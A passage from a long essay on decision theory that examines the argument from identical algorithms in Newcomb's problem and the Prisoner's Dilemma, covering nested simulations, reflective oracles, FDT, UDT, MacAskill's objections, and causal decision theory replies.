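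No computer program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, because a contrarian could run the same program, estimate how likely it is to answer yes, and do the opposite of what it predicts, as with any other predictor. A reflective oracle is therefore a mathematical model of agents who can reason about one another without limit, and nobody can submit one to a program game.

The agents don't have to be identical, but they must consult the same oracle, and the choice of oracle matters. For example, an imitator can pick t at random between 0 and 1, ask whether the other program's probability of cooperating is greater than t, and cooperate if the answer is yes. The answer is yes with exactly that probability, so the imitator cooperates as often as the other program does. If two imitators cooperate with probabilities a and b, the only condition is a = b. Depending on the oracle, both may cooperate,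 both may defect, or both may cooperate 37% of the time. Filan likewise remarked to Oesterheld that the naive simulator could work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle".

Adding Oesterheld's small chance of outright cooperation removes this freedom:

```
a = ε + (1 − ε)b
b = ε + (1 − ε)a
```

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a − b = (1 − ε)(b − a), which is possible only if a = b. Substituting this into the first equation gives a = 1, so both cooperate for certain whichever oracle they use. Each needs to ask only one question instead of running a chain of about 1/ε simulations.

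Suppose instead that each agent asks the oracle how likely the other is to cooperate, treats that probability as fixed, and chooses the move with the higher expected payoff. The oracle makes their predictions correct, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting has the higher expected payoff whatever the probability is. Two exact copies who reason this way therefore both defect and get 1 each, even though they predict each other perfectly.

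## Whether the agents at different levels are identical

The argument from identical algorithms assumes that every chooser in the chain runs the same algorithm on the same input. One can stipulate this for an endless chain, but nobody can run one. In a chain that ends, the last chooser is in a different position from the others because the predictor hasn't simulated anyone to fill her box.

### A chain that ends

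Suppose the predictor runs n nested simulations, so that the real chooser is at level 0 and the innermost one is at level n. Each opaque box depends on the choice at the next level, except the last box, which the predictor fills or leaves empty by a default rule:

```
for each level k from 0 to n − 1:
    the opaque box is full  if and only if  c(k+1) = "one box"
at level n:
    the opaque box is full or empty by default
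```

If nothing in their input tells the choosers which level they are on, a deterministic algorithm returns the same output for all of them. With three simulations and an empty box as the default, they get:

| Output at every level | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

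If the default is a full box, the innermost chooser gets $1,000,000 more in both rows and nothing else changes. The default does not affect level 0 as long as there is at least one simulation, so one-boxing earns the real chooser $1,000,000. In Oesterheld's randomly stopping program, by contrast, each level copies the move of the level below, so the default at the bottom determines what the real program does.

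Step 5 of the argument allowed for only two outcomes, that everyone gets $1,000,000 or everyone gets $1,000, and this needs correcting for a finite chain. There the innermost chooser can also get $0 or $1,001,000, and she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the default is. A timeless agent who doesn't know her level still takes one box, because losing $1,000 at level n is minor compared with gaining $999,000 at every other level.

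### Choosers who know their level

If each room has its level number on the wall, the choosers receive different inputs. They may still run the same algorithm, but determinism no longer guarantees that they choose alike. "What should I do at level 0?" and "What should I do at level 1?" are different computations, just as 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 are.

The agents' choices now depend on whose money they care about. If each wants money for her own level, she treats the contents of her box as fixed, because they depend on a computation she isn't running. Each therefore takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, and the real chooser leaves with $1,000.

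Suppose instead that they all want money only for level 0. The chooser at level 1 takes one box, because this puts the million in the box at level 0. The chooser at level 0 then takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. Nothing at level 2 or deeper affects her winnings, so the choosers there have no reason to prefer either option.

| Do they know their level? | Money they want | Level 1 takes | Level 0 takes | Level 0 gets | Prediction |
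|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | for level 0, or for all levels equally | one box | one box | $1,000,000 | right |
| Yes | for their own level | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | right |
| Yes | for level 0 only | one box | both boxes | $1,001,000 | wrong |

The prediction in the last row fails because the predictor tried to predict somebody who sees a 0 on the wall by simulating somebody who saw a 1. To be reliable, he has to hide the level from the choosers.

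The problem remains if the agents choose a *policy*, a rule that gives a choice for every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that they prefer this version of their theory. Suppose a policy-chooser counts money at all levels equally. One-boxing at any level from 1 to n costs $1,000 there and adds $1,000,000 one level up, but at level 0 it costs $1,000 and adds nothing. The best policy is therefore to take both boxes at level 0 and one box at every other level, which again makes the prediction wrong.

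### The innermost chooser

The predictor must tell every chooser that he has already foreseen her choice and filled the box accordingly. This is true at every level except the last, where he filled the box by default. If he told the innermost chooser the truth, her input would differ from everyone else's, and she would have a good reason to take both boxes. The announcement one level up would then be misleading too, because the predictor would have simulated someone in a different situation from the chooser he was trying to predict. If he corrects that announcement as well, the difference moves up another level, and eventually it reaches level 0. In a finite chain, then, the innermost agent either has a false belief about her box or is not identical to the rest.

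The online post *Omega lies* (Omega is a common name for the predictor) makes this point about a single simulation. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a predictor known to be truthful announces that he has run a simulation of "this problem as presented to an agent running TDT". If the simulated agent really faces the same problem, she hears the same announcement. For that announcement to be true, the predictor must have run another simulation before hers, and the regress starts again.

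The only false thing the predictor has to tell the simulated chooser is that he has *already* filled the box. The simulated box is opaque, so he can wait until she has decided and set its contents to match her choice before she opens it. Her choice at that level then causes the contents of the box, so even a causal decision theorist would take one box there if she knew this.

One commenter on *Omega lies* argued that the predictor says nothing false. In a related problem, the predictor tells a simulated person that a coin came up tails, and the commenter pointed out that the simulated coin did come up tails. This is a fair defence of the claim about the coin. But a claim to have made a prediction would be true in the same way only if the simulated world contained a predictor who had made it, which requires another level of simulation.

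Another commenter suggested a more honest announcement, in which the predictor says that either it is simulating the chooser to see what she will do, or this is reality and it has already predicted her choice. With one simulation, the announcement is true at both levels, and both choosers have the same input. But it changes the problem, because the chooser now knows that she may be a simulation. A reader objected that a chooser who values simulated money as much as real money should take both boxes, since she is probably in one of many simulations.

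For a timeless agent, the better choice depends on the number of simulations. Suppose the predictor runs m separate simulations, each with a box that he fills by default. Compared with one-boxing, two-boxing gains $1,000 in each simulation and loses $999,000 in reality, so it is better only if m is above 999. If only real money counts, as another reader assumed, one-boxing is better for every m.

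The predictor who stops at random avoids the dilemma in a similar way, because he states in his rules that he may have filled the box without simulating anyone. The dilemma arises only if he claims that he definitely made a prediction.

As with Yudkowsky's two Andys, a false announcement doesn't stop the choosers from choosing alike. But in a finite chain, a chooser who understands how the predictor works can't be certain that someone has predicted her choice. She knows that one of the n + 1 choosers has heard something false, and she can't rule out that it is her.

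### What the simulated agent sees

An agent's input also includes whatever she sees. This matters in Bomb, a problem that the philosopher William MacAskill devised as a counterexample to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she simulated you and predicted that you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have kept that box empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining all this.

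According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left. If your algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. He finds this recommendation absurd because you can see the bomb.

A commenter asked what the *simulated* you sees. If the simulation sees no bomb in Left, its input differs from yours, and it takes Left to save $100. If you then see a bomb, the predictor must have made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and you should take Right. The commenter thought a theory like FDT would agree, since the shared algorithm can return "Left" for one input and "Right" for the other.

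Suppose instead that the simulated you also sees the bomb and the note, so you can't tell which of the two you are. If you care only about yourself, whichever one you turn out to be, you should take Right. You lose nothing by this if you are a simulation that ends as soon as you choose, and it saves your life if you are real. If you care equally about both copies, you have a reason to take Left, because a simulation that takes Left makes it almost certain that the real person never faces a bomb. The commenter concluded that this family of theories requires equal concern for both copies, but that human beings plausibly care only about themselves.

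The argument from identical algorithms therefore requires the agents to care about what happens at the other levels, as well as to have the same algorithm and inputs. Otherwise, it makes no sense for each agent to evaluate an option as if everyone took it, as she does in step 4. Two copies can both want "the best for me" and still want different things, because "me" refers to a different copy each time. This difference hardly matters in a long chain of Newcomb boxes, since taking one box benefits everyone but the innermost chooser, but the whole disagreement in Bomb depends on it.

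### Random choices

Copies that use chance can choose differently even if they never learn their level, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post objected. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers two agents with the same algorithm who both decide to toss a coin. They may act differently, but the same deterministic process led each of them to toss, so Topper treats "toss a coin" as the output. The argument still shows that copies choose the same probabilities, but the predictor has to foresee an actual move.

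If the real chooser and her simulation each take one box with probability q, using separate random numbers, their choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 0.82 if q is 0.9 and 0.5 if q is 0.5. An accurate predictor must therefore reproduce the chooser's random numbers as well as her algorithm.

In reply to the objection, one commenter asked when anyone would have a reason to play the Prisoner's Dilemma at random. Copies have no reason to randomize in that game or in Newcomb's problem, because the best shared strategy in both is deterministic, and the output of a good algorithm will be too.

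Chance helps copies who would benefit from choosing differently from one another, like the players in Hofstadter's telegram game, but only if each rolls her own die. If they share one die and follow the same rule, they all make the same choice because they all get the same input.

### Imperfect copies

A simulation of a real person will probably contain mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such mistakes weaken the link between prediction and choice, but deny that they remove it. A cosmic ray might make one of two calculators err, but each display is still good evidence of what the other will show.

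How much the mistakes matter depends on whether they accumulate. Suppose that each level passes an answer up to the next, and that each step preserves the answer with probability p and reverses it with probability 1 − p. Let a(n) be the probability that the answer after n steps agrees with the original one. This happens if it agreed one step earlier and the last step preserved it, or if it disagreed and the last step reversed it:

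```
a(0) = 1
a(n) = p × a(n−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − a(n−1))
```

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the second line gives a(n) − 1/2 = (2p − 1) × (a(n−1) − 1/2). The difference from 1/2 therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step, which means that

```
a(n) = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2
```

For p = 0.99, this gives:

| Steps | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.68 |
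| 100 | 0.57 |

Agreement falls towards 1/2 rather than zero because a second reversal cancels the first. One-boxing has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and a predictor who relied on an answer passed through such a chain would still be that accurate after up to 341 steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 5/7 and the limit is 41 steps.

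Programs that copy moves up a chain are exposed to this decay. Take two of Oesterheld's randomly stopping programs, each with a 1% chance of stopping at each level, and suppose that they also miscopy a move 1% of the time. If c is the probability that each cooperates, then

```
c = 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.99c + 0.01(1 − c))
```

This gives c ≈ 0.67, so a 1% error rate turns certain cooperation into cooperation about two-thirds of the time.

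The Newcomb chain doesn't have this problem, because each chooser decides for herself instead of passing along an answer, and each box depends only on the choice at the next level. If that choice matches hers 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average, whether the predictor runs one simulation or a thousand. Errors don't build up with distance either. If each chooser independently has a 1% chance of departing from what the algorithm should return, any two levels agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802.

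It is hard to know how alike human players are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that inferring "this person will decide as I do" from "this person is like me" would require stronger proof of likeness than anyone could have about a human being. The reply was that the theory is primarily for AIs dealing with other AIs, but that one could apply it to people by assigning a probability that they had the same training in reasoning.

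Another commenter was less willing to assume that the players are alike as the stakes rise, but recognized that two people who both think this way will cooperate over small sums and defect over large ones. The expected-value calculation doesn't support this habit, because multiplying all of Hofstadter's payoffs by 1,000 leaves the threshold at 5/7.

### What counts as the same algorithm

You can compare the code of two programs, but it is less clear what it means for a brain and a predictor's model of that brain to run the same algorithm. The answer matters a great deal to a functional decision theorist, who treats her choice as fixing the output everywhere her algorithm runs.

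MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about where an algorithm is being run. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one, so that for 2 + 3 it shows −5. The machine may be working out the sum and then giving its negative, or it may be doing exactly what ours does, in a country where the minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself settles which. In the same way, he says, whether the predictor has run your algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's simulation. FDT would then recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

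A commenter replied that the two calculators are *isomorphic*, meaning that their states and outputs match one to one, and that this is all the argument needs. If your simulation speaks French, you can compare the case where you say "one box" and it says "une boîte" with the case where you say "two boxes" and it says "deux boîtes". You and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences matter only if something in the problem depends on them.

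This answers the example well, because anyone who knows how the foreign calculator works can see −5 on it and infer that ours will show 5, whatever the minus sign means. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's actions also determine which simulated output corresponds to one-boxing. If he fills the box whenever the simulated hand leaves the $1,000 alone, that movement corresponds to one-boxing. The argument therefore doesn't require identical algorithms, as long as the chooser knows how the outputs correspond. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they take no position on what computations are. They refer to a shared function to simplify the exposition, and allow that one could instead describe the decision-makers as depending on each other.

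MacAskill raises a more difficult objection, that there are too many correspondences. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. With enough freedom in choosing the map, a great many systems run a great many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to map onto your decision algorithm, imagining a different choice would require imagining a different economy too.

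Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, conceded in his reply to MacAskill that this is one of the main obstacles, and that a successful account of computation must not have this consequence. He also thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computation a system runs. For example, he expects that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. People who share his view of the mind therefore have a reason to look for a definition, but that view doesn't provide one.

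One could require the correspondence to hold for untried inputs as well. The foreign calculator passes this test, because the rule "swap the signs" also works for the next sum. A map that someone draws up after studying the economy's records will normally fail, because it gives no way to read off the next result. This requirement would exclude accidental matches, but not crude models that track an agent's choices only in some situations.

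MacAskill bases another objection on such borderline cases. He imagines a series of physical processes that determine whether the opaque box is full. The first merely correlates with one-boxing, as a gene might, and each later one is slightly more like a predictor reasoning about the chooser. At some point FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference. Commenters replied that good decisions often switch abruptly. For example, if one hotel's price gradually rises above another's, a guest will at some point change her booking.

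The comparison leaves something out. When the guest switches, the two hotels are equally good value, so it hardly matters which she picks. If running the same algorithm is all or nothing, one-boxing goes in a single step from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to being $999,000 better. The reply succeeds only if the dependence can come in degrees. Let s be the probability, in the chooser's view, that the contents of the box depend on the output of her algorithm. Otherwise, the box is full with some probability q, whatever she does. The options are then worth:

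```
one box:     s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × q × $1,000,000
both boxes:  (1 − s) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

One-boxing is better when s is above 0.001, and at exactly 0.001 the two options are worth the same. A chooser can therefore be 99% sure that a process has nothing to do with her algorithm and still have good reason to take one box.

This treats s as the agent's uncertainty about a fact, but MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. Demski suggests that the links between an agent's output and the rest of the world might be subjective, like the probabilities she already uses in any decision. Two agents could then disagree about whether the predictor had run their algorithm without either being mistaken. He grants that more of this indeterminacy makes a theory worse.

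## When the two agents are not copies

Agents with different algorithms can also predict each other, and timeless decision theory can handle some of these cases. The driver in the desert, for example, has different options and aims from the hitchhiker, and he predicts her choice by reading her face instead of running her algorithm. She can still work out that she should pay, because she knows how his choice depends on hers. He takes her to town if and only if he foresees that she will pay.

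Timeless decision theory has no general answer for two agents with different options when each bases its choice on how the other's choice depends on its own. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2009 post that the theory needs a rule for such cases.

### Different options and different payoffs

Suppose that Ann has a spare crate of apples and Ben has a van. Ann can give Ben the crate or keep it. Ben can lend Ann the van for a day, for an hour, or not at all. They choose once, at the same moment, without talking. The crate costs Ann 1 and is worth 4 to Ben. A day with the van costs Ben 3 and is worth 5 to Ann, while an hour costs him 1 and is worth 2 to her. The payoffs are (Ann's first):

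| | Ben lends for a day | Ben lends for an hour | Ben keeps the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gives the crate | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Ann keeps the crate | 5, −3 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each is better off giving nothing, whatever the other does, but both prefer either trade to no trade. If Ann knew that Ben would lend the van for a day if and only if he foresaw that she would give the crate, she would compare 4 with 0 and give it. If he would lend it for an hour on the same condition, she would compare 1 with 0 and again give it. But she doesn't know which rule he follows, and she can't rely on symmetry, because none of Ben's three options is "the same" as giving a crate.

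Ann would like to be someone who gives the crate only for a full day, since Ben's best response is then to lend the van for a day and get 1 instead of 0. Ben would like to be someone who never lends it for more than an hour, since Ann's best response is then to give the crate anyway. Their rules combine as follows:

| Ann gives the crate for | Ben lends the van, in return for the crate, for | Consistent outcomes |
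|---|---|---|
| a day only | a day | trade for a day, or no trade |
| a day or an hour | a day | trade for a day, or no trade |
| a day or an hour | an hour | trade for an hour, or no trade |
| a day only | an hour | no trade |

Ann should hold out for a day if Ben gives way to people who hold out, and Ben should hold out if Ann gives way to them. Each needs to know the other's rule before choosing their own. Proof-based programs can cooperate without being alike, but here their programmers would first have to pick the same trade for the programs to look for.

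With more than two agents, there may be no stable agreement. Yudkowsky's post includes a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson about ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote, which commenters reduced to three agents. Suppose A and B agree to take $50 each and leave C with nothing. C then offers B $55 and keeps $45. A offers C $50, B offers A $55, C offers B $55 again, and so on. An equal split is also unstable, because any two agents can vote themselves half each. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, and this remains true even if the three agents are exact copies.

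### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher raised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs like this:

1. The predictor can't run the agent's whole computation, so he reasons briefly about her. She will simulate him, learn what he predicted, and take both boxes.
2. He therefore leaves the opaque box empty.
3. The agent runs the predictor's short computation and finds that he predicted two-boxing.
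4. She treats this as settled, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

The prediction is correct. A slower agent who couldn't run the predictor would know only that he is accurate. She would take one box, which the predictor could also foresee, and she would get $1,000,000. The faster agent gets $999,000 less because of her extra computing power.

She loses out because of how she predictably uses the information. If the predictor had filled the box, she would have computed that too, and taken both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Since she takes both whatever he predicts, the only correct prediction is that she will take both, so he leaves the box empty.

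A similar thing can happen when two players each write down a whole number of dollars, and each gets the amount they wrote unless the total is above $10, when both get nothing. One player is too simple to simulate anyone and always writes $9. The other simulates him, sees that he will write $9, and writes $1, which is the most she can get.

Vladimir Slepnev modelled Drescher's problem formally, with a predictor and an agent that both search for proofs. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than Peano arithmetic and prove it consistent. The agent uses only Peano arithmetic but can search through proofs of any length, so it is an idealisation that no one could run as a program.

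```
predictor():
    search the ZFC proofs of up to N symbols for a proof of the agent's choice
    fill the box only if there is a proof that she takes one box

agent():
    for each payoff, from $1,001,000 down to $0:
        for each option:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this option, I get this payoff":
                take this option
    otherwise take both boxes
```

The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove how it ends. If it ends with a full box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so she takes both. If it ends with an empty box, the best payoff she can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so she still takes both. For large enough N, the predictor can find this argument himself, so he leaves the box empty.

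The agent does better if she and the predictor exchange powers, so that he searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic while she searches only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. She can no longer run his search to its end, but she can prove that he will predict one-boxing if and only if she takes one box. This is because ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of her finite computation. She then proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

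*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* sets out Benja Fallenstein's treatment, which replaces the limits on proof length with imaginary devices. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program halts, and so whether a proof exists. A second-level oracle can do the same for programs that consult a halting oracle. The agent takes one box if the predictor has the second-level oracle and she has the halting oracle and the stronger axioms. If she has the second-level oracle, as in Drescher's case, she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The treatment therefore works only for an agent who can prove that the predictor is accurate but can't work out what he predicted.

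### Whether the agent should stop thinking

A timeless agent would take one box even after computing the prediction, just as the hitchhiker pays after reaching town, if her causal network had an arrow from her own computation to the predictor's. But nobody has a mechanical rule for drawing these arrows. The proof-searching agent instead assigns each option whatever payoff she can prove would follow from it. Once she can prove that the box is empty, she treats it as empty under both options.

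Some commenters think she makes no mistake. They argue that a predictor whose output she can compute is no different from a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and that nobody should give up $1,000 because of what is written on a rock. But the predictor wrote "two boxes" because of how she reasons, and he would have written something else about an agent who ignores her own simulations. There is a better defense of her choice in the formal model. Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so this agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, whereas people facing Newcomb's problem are supposed to know that he is.

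She could avoid the trap by taking one box within her first few steps, since even a weak predictor can run her that far and see her choice. But she needs a reason to stop, and she has to find it in time. Suppose the predictor runs her for N steps, where N has 20 binary digits and no pattern. Any proof about her situation has to include N, so it is more than 20 digits long. If she tries texts in order of length, she must first go through all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 texts of 20 digits. Going through them takes more than N steps, so the predictor stops running her before she reaches the proof. If N is huge but easy to describe, such as 10¹⁰⁰, the proof can be short and this obstacle disappears.

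### A predictor that simulated someone else

A predictor can also simulate one agent and then make his offer to another. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post from 2012, he announces that he has simulated an agent running TDT on this very problem. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if she took both. He then makes the same offer to whoever walks in:

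| Visitor's theory | Takes | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | one box | $1,000,000 |
| CDT | both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The simulated agent hears the same announcement, although it can't be true at every level of a finite chain. A timeless visitor therefore has to accept that she may be the simulation, and that her choice determines what the simulation does. Visitors who follow other decision theories know that the predictor simulated somebody else. They can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they take both. If the transparent box held $999,000 instead of $1,000, they would leave with almost twice as much as the timeless agent.

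The post's other case has ten closed boxes, and a visitor may take only one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box he predicts a timeless agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, he uses the one with the lowest number. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 1/10, so a timeless agent does best by choosing among all ten with equal probability, which gives her a 10% chance of getting the money. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, see that all the boxes tie, and take box 1, which holds the money. If the predictor broke ties at random instead, every visitor would have a 10% chance.

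### Whether the complaint of unfairness succeeds

Anyone can make a theory lose by penalising the people who hold it. In the post's example, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he detects that the visitor runs TDT, and otherwise fills it. Nobody blames TDT for that result. Yudkowsky proposes that in a fair test, payoffs may depend only on what an agent does and is predicted to do.

By that standard, the two-box case is fair, because the predictor never checks which theory the visitor holds and anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Commenters replied that the standard misses a kind of unfairness, since everybody except the timeless agent knows they are not the simulation. She lacks that knowledge because of the theory she runs, whatever she chooses.

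This reply does defend her choice. If timeless agents took both boxes here, the simulated one would too, and the real one would get $1,000. One commenter pointed out that switching to causal decision theory on hearing the announcement would not help her either, because the simulated agent would also switch. Given her theory, $1,000,000 is the most she can get, even though others get more.

Another variant separates these two standards of success. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads, or a TDT agent if it lands tails. The simulated causal agent takes both boxes and the timeless one takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. A timeless visitor averages $500,000 and a causal one $501,000. (The comment that introduced this case gives $500,500, but a two-boxer gets the visible $1,000 whichever way the coin lands.) Another commenter compared what any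 two theories would earn in their places:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Your theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box pays $499,000 more in either column. The causal agent comes out ahead only because the other theory recommends taking one box, and she would have even more money if her own theory did too.

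The complaint fails, however, as a defence of TDT's general ambitions. The post tested the hope that one theory would do at least as well as every other on all fair problems, and its method of constructing problems works against any theory. Fallenstein made this precise for agents that search for proofs. Given a theory, one can construct a problem that computes the theory's choice in that problem, then gives the second-best payoff to every agent that makes the same choice and the best payoff to every agent that doesn't. The payoff depends only on the choice, yet an agent following the theory never gets the best payoff.

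Commenters considered whether timeless agents could escape the problem by differing slightly from one another. They imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a remark in the code giving the program's name. If the predictor reveals that he simulated Alice, Alice has to take one box, but Bob can safely take both because he can see that the simulated code isn't his. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between them, though, they should cooperate. This looks inconsistent, because Bob treats Alice's code as different from his own in the first case and equivalent to it in the second. The commenters concluded that Alice has different inputs in the two cases. In the predictor's simulation, Alice was examining a copy of herself, so her situation differed from Bob's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program is examining one that differs from it only in name, so their situations match.

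Alice still loses to Bob with this trick. The post also raises the concern that programs which prove themselves unconnected whenever they can might end up cooperating only with exact clones. The trick fails if the predictor says only that he simulated "a TDT agent", because Bob then can't rule out that he was the one simulated.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Yudkowsky's 2009 post also describes a case, now called *counterfactual mugging*, for which he had no theory. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $1,000. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the money. A policy of paying gains $499,500 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000), and a policy of refusing gains nothing. But you already know that you won't get the $1,000,000.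 A timeless agent can revise facts that depend on her computation, such as whether the driver picked her up, but the coin toss doesn't depend on it.

Within weeks, Wei Dai answered with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which proposed what came to be called **updateless decision theory** (UDT). The agent considers every world she cares about, each described as a program, and works out how they would all turn out if her algorithm returned a given output for her present input. She weights these worlds by the probabilities she started with. In the mugging, she pays after heads because her output there also determines the prediction in the tails world, which still has a weight of one half.

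She never explicitly updates her probabilities on what she sees. Worlds that don't depend on her output for this input make no difference to the comparison. In ordinary cases this gives the same answers as updating. If she has to give probabilities for draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the first ball is red, her best probability that the next is red is 4/9.

Dai's original version of updateless decision theory picks the best output for one input at a time. Later versions choose a whole policy, which specifies an output for every input. The difference matters if two copies in rooms marked 1 and 2 win a prize only by pressing different buttons. A policy such as "press left in room 1 and right in room 2" guarantees the prize, but an agent who considers only her own room can't tell which button to press.

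Ignoring observations isn't enough for Drescher's problem, because the agent learns the prediction by calculating it. Dai leaves such calculations to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and if this subroutine simulates the predictor, the prediction again looks fixed. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) has the agent choose her policy early, while she still knows little. She uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and improves them as it runs. Early on, she still believes that the prediction will match her policy, so she adopts the policy of taking one box whatever she later computes. A weak predictor can foresee this, so she gets the million. But if she chooses too early, she may know too little to find a good policy, and if she waits too long, she will already have computed the prediction.

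An updateless agent can take both boxes from a predictor who simulated a TDT agent, if she can tell that her choice isn't linked to that agent's. She would be at the same disadvantage as the TDT agent if the predictor had simulated an updateless agent instead. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, by Fallenstein, gives a partial remedy. On any problem that provably rewards only the choice made, a proof-searching updateless agent does at least as well as a given rival if her axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival would choose and what it would get. This is consistent with the recipe for making any theory lose, because an agent with new axioms is different from the one the problem was designed to defeat, and the recipe produces a losing problem for the new agent too.

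The remedy also doesn't cover predictors who rely on proofs about the agent. Suppose one predictor pays her if Peano arithmetic proves that she presses left, and another pays her if it proves that she presses right. She knows which of them she is facing, but no agent whose choices depend only on what is provable can get paid by both. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and such an agent would press the same button both times. So if Peano arithmetic proved that she presses different buttons, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

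Choosing policies in advance doesn't settle the trade between Ann and Ben either. If Ann commits early to giving the crate only for a full day with the van, she gets 4, as long as Ben thinks for longer and gives way. Ben has the same reason to commit early to lending the van for no more than an hour. If both commit, they don't trade and each gets 0.

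## Whether matching outputs are a reason to take one box

A causal decision theorist can accept that copies always choose alike and still take both boxes. In her view, the choices match because they come from the same algorithm. The predictor ran it this morning and she is running it now, but neither run affects the other. The dominance argument therefore still applies, and taking both boxes makes her $1,000 richer than taking one would. Lewis gave this reason for taking the thousand, and thought it held for two prisoners "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike".

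She therefore accepts the first three steps of the argument from identical algorithms but rejects the fourth, which lets each chooser evaluate an option as if everyone in the chain took it.

### What the choice leaves unchanged

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel gave the causal view an exact form, as Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. On Sobel's reading, "if I did A, B would be the case" is true in two situations:

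- B is the case, and would remain the case if I did A.
- B is not the case, but would be the case as a causal consequence of my doing A.

A full box would remain full if you took both, so you would get $1,001,000. An empty box would remain empty if you took it alone, because leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't cause money to appear, so you would get nothing. The match between you and your copy affects how likely you think the box is to be full, but it doesn't affect either conditional. A causal theorist who walks out with $1,000 will therefore say that she would have had nothing if she had taken one box, even if she is sure that the predictor never errs.

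The same dispute arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1977 and again in 1985, Lawrence Davis defended an argument from symmetry for cooperating in a single game, according to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). Like Hofstadter's argument, it relies on the players being so alike that they will make the same choice. Lewis noted that Davis considers players who are alike because both are rational, but that players can also be alike because they are irrational in the same way. Lewis's objection to cooperating is the same in both cases.

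Some philosophers object to Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the charge that Lewis overlooked differences in what the choosers know. But the causal objection to step 4 doesn't depend on Lewis's claim, since it applies to each problem separately.

Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting guarantees a higher minimum payoff, and defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Howard considers the last argument the most powerful. All three rely on outcomes in which the players choose differently, which exact copies can't reach.

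The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends cooperators with this reply. It adds that people find it more intuitive to cooperate with an atom-by-atom replica of themselves, but that this may be partly because they sympathize with the replica. Sympathy would change the payoffs, so the intuition is weak evidence about selfish players.

### Why impossible outcomes don't settle the matter

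The causal theorist can answer that an outcome may be impossible even if her choice isn't what rules it out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that supports her, the XOR blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter in only two cases: you have no termites and would pay, or you have termites and would refuse. You receive the letter, which explains all this.

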